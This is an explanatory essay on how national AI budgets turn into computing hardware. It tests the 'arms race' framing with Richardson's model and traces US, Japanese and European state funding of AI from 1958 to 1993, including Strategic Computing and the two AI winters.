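# National AI budgets, arms races and the growth of computing power for AI

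## How government money becomes computing hardware, and what makes spending a race

Governments have paid for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and for the machines it runs on, since the late 1950s, often because a rival state seemed about to pull ahead. Politicians and newspapers now routinely describe the United States and China as running an AI race, and the size of their spending plans seems to fit that description. In April 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) asked Congress for $46 billion for AI infrastructure in its 2027 budget. China was reportedly preparing a five-year programme of $295 billion (Al Majalla, *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*, 2026).

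Private firms buy most of the chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI systems and put companies' share of total performance at 80% in 2025. Al Majalla compares nearly $300 billion of private American AI investment in 2025 with a little over $7 billion of federal AI contracts in 2026. The ratio is roughly forty to one, though the years differ and investment covers more than chips. If rivalry between governments drives the growth in computing power, it must do so largely through private spending.

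"Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators typically have dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and support for short number formats of 16 or 8 bits. Engineers measure their speed in arithmetic operations per second, and use exaflops (EFLOPS), or 10^18 operations per second, for large systems. A chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, so totals can be compared only at the same numerical precision.

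Money spent on lasting assets such as chips, data centres and power supply is called capital expenditure, or capex. In March 2025, the largest AI system that Pilz and colleagues knew of was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 accelerator chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a performance of 200 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That works out to about $35,000 per chip, including the surrounding hardware, so a billion dollars bought fewer than 30,000 chips.

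### The channels

The most direct way for a government to turn money into computing hardware is to buy it. The $46 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) is largely for such purchases. Officials want government-owned infrastructure instead of the scattered GPU clusters that the department has bought ad hoc. This would include regional computing centres at home and abroad and containerised units for use in the field. However, part of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and operate.

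Research grants pay for computing hardware indirectly, when a university wins money for a project and spends some of it on machines. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid this way for the time-shared computers of Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Subsidies to chip factories are even less direct. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, which help build plants that may make accelerators years later.

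A state can also be an investor. The Pentagon has asked for $1.0 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy stakes in companies and then fund itself from the returns. Its many targets include AI hardware, critical minerals and energy. China's government guidance funds work similarly on a far larger scale, taking equity stakes to steer capital into chosen industries.

Loans and guarantees let a government support more investment with the same budget. The same Pentagon request includes $20.0 billion of "credit subsidy" for its Office of Strategic Capital, none of it reserved for AI. A credit subsidy is the estimated cost to taxpayers of lending, after repayments. The Department of War would use the $20.0 billion to support $200 billion of lending authority, or ten dollars of loans for each budgeted dollar if the office used all of it.

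The other channels barely appear in spending budgets. Virginia gives up revenue by exempting qualifying data centres from its sales tax on servers. China Mobile, a state-controlled telephone company, buys AI servers with its own income. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where private companies could build AI data centres with power plants alongside. Trade rules also change what a rival country buys, at almost no cost to the government that imposes them. After the US restricted sales of Nvidia's best accelerators to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower ones for Chinese customers.

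### Following a dollar from request to outlay

American public money passes through four stages, and press reports often quote a figure without naming its stage. The President's budget is only a request (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*, 2020). Congress then passes an appropriation, which gives the agency legal authority to commit the government to pay, but no cash (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Budget Authority*, 2022). The agency incurs an obligation when it signs a contract, and the Treasury makes an outlay when it pays the bill.

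Suppose Congress appropriates $10 billion for AI chips in 2027. That year, officials sign contracts for $4 billion of chips, and suppliers deliver and are paid for $1 billion of them. Reporters could then write that the government "spent" $10 billion, $4 billion or $1 billion on AI chips in 2027, and cite a document for any of the three figures.

Defence purchases widen these gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon usually has three years to commit procurement money, and Congress normally grants the full price of a usable item in one year even if the work takes several. A sudden jump in appropriations therefore overstates how fast hardware arrives. New programmes often start late, too. *Defense Budget* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Pentagon ran on continuing resolutions for part of 45 of the last 49 fiscal years.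 These stopgap laws generally continue existing programmes and bar new ones.

The type of account also affects what the money can buy. Procurement money pays for capital assets, while the Pentagon buys services, including rented computing, mostly from other accounts. Defence Blog, in *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, found only $4.2 billion for the AI programme in the procurement tables. The other nine-tenths of the $46 billion is presumably in research or operations accounts, which could pay for staff and services as well as machines.

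All of that $46 billion depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure outside the annual appropriations. Ending Senate debate on an ordinary spending bill takes a three-fifths vote. The law limits debate on a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority is enough to pass it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). The House and Senate must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs their committees to write the bill. In current practice, the Congressional Research Service adds, those instructions cover only direct (or "mandatory") spending, which Congress controls through laws other than the annual appropriations acts.

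Republicans used the procedure for roughly $150 billion of extra defence money in the 2026 budget cycle, according to MeriTalk, in *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*. The 2027 request, for $350 billion, has gone less well. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". The House adopted a resolution with room for $60 billion of defence spending by a two-vote margin, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*. As of 12 November 2026, Congress had not approved the $46 billion.

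A Chinese headline figure is harder to place on this ladder because it may combine grants from central and local governments, loans from state banks, capital spending by state-owned companies and private co-investors' stakes in a guidance fund. Al Majalla notes that state-backed and state-owned bodies play a much larger part in financing AI infrastructure in China than in the United States, but gives no breakdown of the $295 billion. The counting method can change a total tenfold. American budget tables list the Pentagon's loan programme at $20 billion, but counting the capital to be mobilised, as many Chinese announcements do, would give $200 billion.

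### Richardson's model of a race

In a spending race each side raises its spending because the other does, or because it believes that the other does. The "because" is what needs proving, and the usual tool for thinking about it is a century old. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the causes of that war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as a pair, where x and y are the two sides' levels of arms or of spending:

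dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is the rate at which the first side's spending changes. The term k is how strongly that side reacts to its rival, and a is how strongly the cost of its existing spending holds back further increases. The constant g is the pressure to spend that doesn't depend on the rival's current level, which Richardson thought of as grievance. For AI, g would also have to include commercial demand, scientific ambition and any other reason a country would buy chips if it had no rivals. The second equation has the same terms for the other side.

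If the two sides are equal, with a = 0.5, g = 10 and spending measured in billions of dollars a year, spending settles at x = y = g/(a − k).

| Reaction to the rival (k) | Spending settles at | Part due to the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 80 |
| above 0.5 | no stable level | – |

The higher k already is, the more a further increase adds to each budget. Raising k from zero to 0.3 adds 30 to each budget, and raising it again to 0.4 adds another 50. Once k exceeds 0.5, each side's reaction outweighs the restraint of cost, and in the model both budgets grow without limit. In practice, one side runs out of money or, as Richardson feared, goes to war.

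The spiral occurs only if both countries react to each other's spending. When the two sides differ, spending settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, so a strong reaction by one country does not cause a spiral if the other ignores it. If the first country reacts at 0.4 and the second does not react at all, the second stays at 20 and the first settles at 36, well short of 100.

The bookkeeping described above also matters in this model because governments react to what they think their rival spends. If each side overestimates the other's spending by half, perhaps because it mistakes a headline total for public money, a true k of 0.4 acts like 0.6, and spending that would have levelled off at 100 grows without limit.

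Smith cautions against relying too heavily on the equations. Richardson never specified what x and y stand for, and he called the result a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The conclusions also weaken with more than two countries, because three countries can form an unstable system even when every pair among them is stable. The model is best treated as a way to distinguish reaction, cost and independent demand.

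### The security dilemma

The reaction term can be large even when neither state wants to attack the other. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This can happen with computing hardware because an outside analyst can estimate a data centre's size and power draw but cannot see whether its accelerators are processing invoices or preparing cyberattacks, and the owner can switch quickly between the two. A cautious planner allows for the worse use and asks for more compute at home, which leaves the first state's planners with the same problem.

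Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a state owns, or keeps under its own jurisdiction, so as not to depend on others. That aim is defensive, but the Pentagon, which files its $46 billion under "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", describes the purpose as "enduring strategic advantage". A reader in Beijing could reasonably take that phrase to mean that the United States intends to stay ahead of China.

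Two states in a security dilemma would both prefer to hold back if each could be sure the other would too. Inspection and reassurance are therefore more useful than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other standard model of arms races, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does.

### Telling a race from two countries that spend

Budgets that rise together are weak evidence of a race. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his equations. But as Smith points out, the same curve can come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence, or from both countries reacting to a third. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further and argued that arms build-ups are mostly "inner-directed", driven by each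 state's own armaments policy. In AI, better chips and the commercial success of chatbots are an obvious common cause, since they gave every government a reason to spend at about the same time.

Even in Richardson's model, spending figures alone would not show whether two countries are racing. If both sides in the earlier example start at 20 and k is 0.4, each reaches about 51 after five years, on the way to 100. Two countries that ignore each other, with k at zero, follow exactly the same curve if they also start at 20 and have the same g of 10 but a drag of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

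Better evidence of a race would link one side's spending decisions to the other's. Before the First World War, Britain had a stated policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, a rare case of a government coming close to publishing its value of k. Where there is no such policy, the timing of budget changes helps. A budget that jumps after news of a rival's programme, and not after a domestic product launch or a change of government, suggests a reaction to the rival. So does a cut that follows news that the rival has spent less than expected. If spending grows just as fast in countries with no serious rival in AI, the race explains little of the growth elsewhere.

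Official reasons for spending deserve some suspicion, because citing a rival helps justify a bigger budget. In its budget request, the Pentagon justifies the $46 billion largely by pointing to waste, calling its disconnected GPU clusters inefficient and fiscally unsustainable. It mentions the need to stay ahead of adversaries under a separate $500 million item. This is weak evidence for the inner-directed account.

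Smith reports that most surveys of formal tests find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type anywhere. India and Pakistan are one of the better cases. Their military spending followed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. The estimates also shift with the measure of spending and the control variables, so a determined researcher can usually find a version that confirms what he already believed. National AI budgets are much less suited to these tests, because most are only a few years old and counted by different methods.

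### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Some analysts reject the term "arms race" for AI altogether. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, not a weapon, and that countries adopt it across their whole economies. He grants that military competition exists and is dangerous, partly because fear of losing may tempt states to field systems they have not properly tested. An essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) objects that the military image turns a broad source of economic growth into a zero-sum contest.

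Scharre also disputes that the spending amounts to an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology. This part of his case is more vulnerable to changes in budgets. The $46 billion alone would be about 3% of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon wants for 2027, if Congress granted both.

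AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, so the term "arms race" is not literally accurate, and the difference somewhat weakens the analogy. A rival's extra warhead is only a threat, but much of its extra compute goes to search engines and office software, so a sensible government should react less to the compute. In Richardson's terms, g, the push to spend regardless of the rival, should be large, and k, the reaction to the rival's spending, should be modest. But his equations do not require weapons, and biologists apply the same idea to foxes and rabbits. If two governments buy accelerators because of each other, they are in a spending race, whatever the accelerators are used for.

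Governments may also talk themselves into a race. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, declarations of an arms race are usually political rhetoric, used in part to press for more money. Contributions to a June 2026 Bennett School collection warn that describing AI spending as a race can make it one, whether or not the description was accurate at first. An official who hears every week that the country is in a race will give more weight (k) to the rival's budget when drafting the country's next one.

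## 1958–1993: two rounds of state funding and the two AI winters

Governments have been through two earlier rounds of AI spending in which rivalry played a large part. Both ended long ago, so historians can compare what officials promised with what they spent, which nobody can yet do for the plans of 2026. Each round was followed by an "AI winter", a period of reduced AI funding and interest. Historians usually date the first to the mid-1970s and the second to around 1990. The term comes from a 1984 conference, where Roger Schank and others who remembered the 1970s warned that disappointment could spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, in a chain reaction like a nuclear winter.

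*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed account of the American side. The Pentagon's research agency commissioned the history and later withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman never got complete access to the agency's files, though they saw more than an outsider would have.

### Sputnik, ARPA and the first AI laboratories

From 1954, four years before ARPA was founded, the CIA and other American agencies funded one branch of AI, machine translation, because they wanted to read Russian documents and scientific reports quickly during the Cold War. Georgetown University and IBM gave a public demonstration that year, using 49 selected sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers wrote of a "bilingual machine".

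The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and President Eisenhower created ARPA within the Pentagon in 1958. The army, navy and air force were duplicating one another's missile and space projects, and part of ARPA's job was to hold down spending by screening their ideas and stopping the bad ones. ARPA began serious work on computing only in 1962, when it set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work together interactively.

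IPTO had a director, a few programme managers and one or two secretaries, and often decided on a proposal within weeks. Most of its money went to a few universities, especially MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that ARPA asked no questions in the 1960s: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

The sums were small by later standards. MIT's Project MAC received about $2.2 million in 1963 and roughly $3 million a year after that, and not all of it was for AI. MAC stood for both "machine-aided cognition" and "multiple access computer", a machine that many people could use at once. According to Roland and Shiman, IPTO spent less than $1 billion in its first two decades, an average of under $50 million a year for all of computing, including AI.

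Much of this money paid for access to machines. Powerful mainframes were so large and expensive that only a few centres could have them, which was one reason the funding was so concentrated. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began partly as a way to save money on hardware. Larry Roberts, who led the project, wanted ARPA's laboratories to share computers over a network so that the agency would not have to supply a mainframe to every site. IPTO also supported ILLIAC IV, which the University of Illinois completed in 1972. It was the fastest computer in the world until it was shut down in 1981, but it was hard to program and had been enormously expensive to build and debug. Its speed came from many processors working in parallel, an idea the agency later returned to.

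Rivalry with the Soviet Union, of the kind Richardson's model describes, explains why a defence agency with this much freedom existed and had a budget, but it explains much less about how the agency spent the money. Licklider and his successors thought that better computers would be good for the country and that military uses would follow, and they chose projects largely on technical promise.

### What the cuts of 1966–1976 took away

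Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1964 the US National Research Council, worried by the lack of progress, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Federal support then largely stopped because the machines didn't work well enough, even though the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued and the Soviets were publishing as much Russian as ever. The government had spent about $20 million on the work since 1954, an average of under $2 million a year.

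The Mansfield Amendment to the defence appropriation for 1970 barred the Pentagon from basic research without a military purpose. It was not aimed at AI; Senator Mike Mansfield, like much of Congress, thought the Pentagon was out of control in Vietnam and wanted it to stick to its main business. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Pentagon kept the rules it had written to comply. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to ARPA's name, making it DARPA.

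The amendment changed the kind of work that officials could defend, but it took no fixed sum away from AI. At the start of the 1970s about 60% of IPTO's budget went to basic research and 40% to applied work, and by the second half of the decade those shares had roughly reversed. Roberts, who ran the office in the early 1970s, recalled that it began to stress possible impact over theory in its submissions to Congress on AI. Some of the shift was therefore in how the office described its work, though he also said that it had to take on more development work to make its programme defensible.

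George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, enforced the change. He asked what was new in each proposal, how anyone would measure its success and what the intermediate tests would be. He was not persuaded when AI researchers told him that they were too busy to write proposals or that their field was too complicated to explain. Heilmeier held IPTO's total budget flat, which was a real cut after inflation, and moved AI money towards practical systems such as a simulated navy command centre. He also backed the development of Lisp machines, computers that were built to run the programming language most American AI researchers used and that later played a part in the second AI winter.

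His best-known cut was to speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA had begun a five-year programme to build systems that could understand sentences from a limited vocabulary in nearly real time. Carnegie Mellon and two other groups demonstrated systems at the programme's end in 1976. Harpy, one of Carnegie Mellon's, came closest to the targets, largely because its builders had hard-wired information about what a speaker might say. Roland and Shiman attribute the drastic cut in speech funding to Heilmeier, who took office only in 1975. That makes 1974 a doubtful date for the cut, though a popular account says DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year with Carnegie Mellon that year, after finding that the system understood words only in a particular order. Whichever date is right, the loss was probably around $3 million a year.

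Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised DARPA too much and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal. He also recalled that some people at the agency wanted to teach certain groups a lesson by cutting their $2-million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

A single report led Britain to cut its AI funding. The Science Research Council, which financed university research, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess AI, and in 1973 he concluded that it had failed to reach its "grandiose objectives". His main technical objection was combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that methods that work on toy examples become too slow on real ones. John McCarthy, who had invented Lisp, replied that AI researchers had known about this from the beginning.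 Support shrank anyway, and AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Accounts of the cut usually list the departments that survived without giving the amount of money lost.

### How deep the first winter was

The American cuts each came to a few million dollars a year. DARPA as a whole was also shrinking. Its director told Congress in 1981 that the agency's funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976, and it had still not regained its 1970 level by 1979. So the cuts that AI researchers saw as a judgement on their field were partly due to a general squeeze on defence research after the Vietnam War. The squeeze ended fairly soon, and IPTO's budget rose from its 1979 low to $82 million by 1982.

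The historian Thomas Haigh goes further and argues that there was no first winter. He points to the AI group within the main American computing society, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, since a student could join without a grant, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a field in general retreat. A few large laboratories that depended on DARPA lost a lot of funding while AI spread to places that had never received much from DARPA.

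The US government's role in computing was also shrinking. It paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s, half in 1965 and a quarter in 1975. Its share of the computers in use fell faster, from more than 50% in the 1950s to 5% in 1975. By the time of the first winter, a cut in government AI budgets could badly hurt AI researchers but barely affect the growth of computing power.

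### Japan's Fifth Generation project and its disputed budget

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had been built from vacuum tubes, then transistors, then increasingly dense chips. The fifth was meant to have human-like intelligence. Robert Cooper, who had become DARPA's director a few months earlier, thought the main motive was translation, because the language barrier put Japan at a constant disadvantage with Western countries.

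Accounts of the cost range from about 57 billion yen to "billions" of dollars. The yen figure is better because it is in the currency Japan paid in and counts money spent rather than announced. It equals about $230 million at the 1982 exchange rate of about 250 yen to the dollar, and nearly $450 million at the 1992 rate of about 127. At every exchange rate in those ten years, it was less than half a billion dollars. The figure covers only public money, not whatever Japanese companies spent on their own related work.

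Japan reportedly planned to spend much more than it did. The ministry is often said to have set aside $850 million in 1981. Reports of such plans reached Washington, where Robert Kahn, IPTO's director, wrote in September 1982 that the Japanese intended to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. Japan actually spent an average of about $23 million a year over ten years, at the 1982 exchange rate. If Kahn's comparison were based on that amount, the United States would have been spending less than $5 million a year, which is hard to believe when IPTO alone had $82 million. If it were based on $850 million spread over ten years, American spending would have been about $17 million a year, which is at least conceivable.

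### How DARPA used Japan to sell Strategic Computing

Kahn made a growing budget a condition of taking the IPTO job in 1979, before anyone in Washington had heard of the Fifth Generation. Roland and Shiman give three reasons for his ambition. He believed that computers would transform society, and he thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances. The third reason, Japan, became a factor two years later.

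In his 1982 proposal, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of IPTO's existing programmes, and justified the spending by competition with Japan. Cooper sent the proposal back because it barely covered military uses. In the next draft, of May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival, but the research programme was largely the same. By October the document had become a plan for a ten-year Strategic Computing programme, costing about $600 million in its first phase.

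Cooper again used the threat of Japan to persuade Congress, even though he and Kahn had visited the country and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had made the trip to collect material for that argument.

Congress needed little persuading. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom IPTO had long funded, published *The Fifth Generation* with Pamela McCorduck in 1983, warning that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Feigenbaum told a House committee much the same and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that should respond. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, accused DARPA of indifference to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista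 thought he should spend substantially more. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

Only part of the American government was reacting to Japan's budget, although the timing suggests a simple case of one country responding to another. Congress responded to Japan, or to what it had heard about Japan. Kahn and Cooper were responding to Congress, and would have wanted the programme anyway. But Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, did take the Fifth Generation seriously, as did Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory. Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, so legislators had some reason to expect the same in AI.

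A group of American companies also responded by opening the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in 1983, a joint research venture whose annual budget approached $70 million by 1985. Many of its founding members were wary of taking government money because of the red tape.

### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain answered Japan with the Alvey Programme, announced in 1983 and worth £350 million over five years. The government was to pay about £200 million and industry the rest. The programme revived AI research on a large scale ten years after the Lighthill report, but it also funded work on chips, software engineering and human-machine interfaces. The government did not finance a second phase.

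The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, started in 1984. Its first phase was worth about 1.5 billion ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro, over five years. The Community paid half, and the participating companies and institutes paid the rest. It too covered information technology in general, from microelectronics to office systems.

Government money for Alvey was worth roughly $300 million at the time, and the Community's half of ESPRIT about $600 million. Strategic Computing eventually cost about $1 billion. Each of these three responses used about as much public money as the Japanese project, or more, and Alvey and ESPRIT did so in half the time. The comparison is partly unfair, since Japan had other computing programmes and the Western totals cover much more than AI. But the Fifth Generation was probably the cheapest of the four programmes, or close to it, despite the headlines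 it attracted.

### What Strategic Computing spent

DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman's annual figures, which mix spending and allocations, show how far the money fell behind the plan.

| Fiscal year | 1983 plan ($m) | Result ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 50 requested |
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 spent |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 allocated, 104 usable |
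| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 allocated |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 allocated |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 allocated |

From 1985 to 1988 the programme received about 23% less than planned. If it cost $1 billion in all, the budgets for the other six years (1984 and 1989 to 1993) must have totalled roughly $580 million, or a little under $100 million a year. The annual budget did not reach the planned $150 million in any year for which there is a figure.

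Most of the 1985 shortfall was money transferred to another programme. Kahn had wanted to develop gallium arsenide chips, which were expected to be faster than silicon chips and better able to survive a nuclear explosion. In 1984 DARPA moved that work, along with most of Strategic Computing's chip budget, to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

The 1986 cut was deeper, and AI's performance had little to do with it. Congress reduced funding for defence research, and in December 1985 it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic cuts across the federal budget. Reagan exempted military pay and missile defence, so other defence programmes absorbed more of the cuts. Between January and July 1986, the computing office's share of Strategic Computing fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. DARPA's new leaders also had other priorities,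 including anti-tank weapons and an aircraft meant to fly to the edge of space. The aircraft alone took $100 million in 1987.

AI's budget was cut less than the hardware budget that year. AI funding within the programme fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, while the budget for new computer designs, which DARPA called "architectures", fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. In 1987 AI had $22.9 million, less than a quarter of the programme's money, although outsiders often took the programme for an AI project. Architectures had $20.7 million, and the other $59 million or so was chiefly for military applications, the remaining chip work and shared equipment. DARPA also cut about $6 million more of work on chips and packaging that year.

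### The machines it bought

Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible. Those computers would run AI software, and the software would run military systems at the top. Of the four layers, the computers did best.

Conventional computers of the time sent every instruction through one or a few central processors. DARPA backed parallel machines, which divide a problem among many processors working at once. The most famous was the Connection Machine. Danny Hillis conceived it at MIT, and his company, Thinking Machines, built it with DARPA's support. The second model, from April 1987, had about 65,000 simple processors, and by 1988 it could sustain between 2 and 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. DARPA placed at least sixteen of them with research organisations over two and a half years, though the navy and the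 missile defence office paid for some.

The agency also supported Warp, a parallel computer from Carnegie Mellon, and the Butterfly, from the Massachusetts firm BBN. Intel helped to fit each processor of Warp's successor, iWarp, on a single chip. After a call for new designs in April 1987, the agency awarded fifteen contracts worth $55.7 million. Stephen Squires, who ran this part of the programme, dropped other projects when the budget fell, including two machines at Columbia University. He also obtained money from the missile defence office, which gave $15.2 million in 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992. Strategic Computing's own budget therefore understates what the government spent on these machines, since a good part of the money came from efforts to counter the Soviet threat.

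Buying finished computers was a minor budget item, for which DARPA had about $10 million in 1988 and $5 million in 1989. Because of this shortage, some of the military projects never received the parallel computers they expected, and researchers could not write software for machines they did not have.

MOSIS, a cheaper service that DARPA had launched in 1979 and Strategic Computing helped pay for, may have done as much good. Researchers and students could send in a chip design electronically. MOSIS combined many designs into one production run, so each customer got working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. At its peak in 1989 it handled 1,880 projects. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that the Geometry Engine, an early graphics chip, was among the designs that went through MOSIS. Nobody at DARPA was planning for graphics chips to become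 the main hardware of AI, as they later did.

The reviewer counts parallel computing as the programme's big success because it proved that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of weak processors. Opinions at the time were more mixed. In 1993 Congress's auditor complained that DARPA had emphasised hardware too much while the software was too primitive to make it useful. It also complained that DARPA had favoured Thinking Machines and Intel over their competitors. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

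### What the military applications achieved

Cooper had insisted on a demonstration project for each of the armed services. The army's was meant to be a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, to scout a position and report back. The planners estimated that this would need an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules. They expected it to need about 6,500 rules and to apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. By 1987 the vehicle could avoid obstacles on a test site in Denver, but DARPA cancelled it soon afterwards. A related vehicle at Carnegie Mellon drove slowly around a Pittsburgh park.

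The air force was to get a Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Lockheed's version impressed everyone at a demonstration in March 1988. DARPA, under pressure to show results, then told the air force to stop experimenting and build something it could install in an existing aircraft. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success". Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, called it a failure, and no such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

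The navy did best, probably because its own staff used the software while researchers were still building it. An expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters kept track of which ships were ready for duty. By 1987 it took ninety minutes to do work that had taken the staff fifteen hours. Another system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to test it with made-up data and could not see the real data the navy entered.

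The largest claim for the programme concerns DART, a tool for planning military transport that American forces used in the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman note that it reportedly saved the Pentagon more than Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, went further and said that it had repaid thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months, though he had every reason to say so. *ARPA and SCI* remarks that this could equally show how expensive wars are, or how little the government had ever spent on AI. DART was probably useful, but how much it saved is much less certain, because nobody knows what the planners would have done without it.

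### Why DARPA cut AI in the late 1980s

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. Unlike Heilmeier, he did not object to research for its own sake. He thought that AI was possible in principle but that computers were still too slow and, more importantly, that the field had run out of ideas. He said DARPA was swimming against the current when it should have been a surfer waiting for a wave. After Carnegie Mellon's researchers spent half an hour presenting three years of progress, he told them that he saw no improvement because he saw no new ideas.

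His main target was expert systems, and he had a good case against them. The medical program MYCIN had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. Strategic Computing had promised systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second, that could serve several applications. *ARPA and SCI* argues that the hardware arrived more or less as promised, but the expert systems could not make use of it. Writing rules by hand never became practical on that scale, and the systems handled images and sound badly. On this view, the quarrels among DARPA's managers, which Roland and Shiman cover at length, made little difference. Roland and Shiman themselves blame erratic management as well as the technology. Better management might have produced a more useful navigation program or saved the Pilot's Associate, but it probably would not have rescued the general-purpose expert system.

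The office's funding for AI and robotics, counting both Strategic Computing and its ordinary research, fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. But Schwartz raised the budgets for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, and started programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. The usual claim that Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988 is therefore too strong. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of the basic AI research funding for 1991.

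The money Schwartz took from AI and its applications went largely to parallel computers and their software. Squires now wanted a machine capable of a trillion operations a second, and scientists who modelled the weather or the flow of air around a wing were better customers for it than AI researchers. From 1990 his programme moved into a new multi-agency federal effort called High Performance Computing. Strategic Computing stopped publishing annual reports after 1988, and DARPA's directors gradually stopped mentioning it to Congress. In 1993 Strategic Computing disappeared from the budget without any formal account of whether it had produced intelligent machines.

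### How much of the second winter was commercial

A much larger collapse had already begun in private industry. In the early 1980s companies had eagerly adopted expert systems. One of these, XCON, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and reportedly saved the company $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on their own staff. An industry grew up to supply them, with companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp selling software for building expert systems and others such as Symbolics selling Lisp machines.

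The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and software firms sold versions of the language for them, so customers no longer had a reason to buy an expensive special-purpose computer. An industry worth about half a billion dollars quickly lost most of its business, and most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Expert systems lasted a little longer, but XCON and others like it proved costly to update, could not learn, and made absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs.

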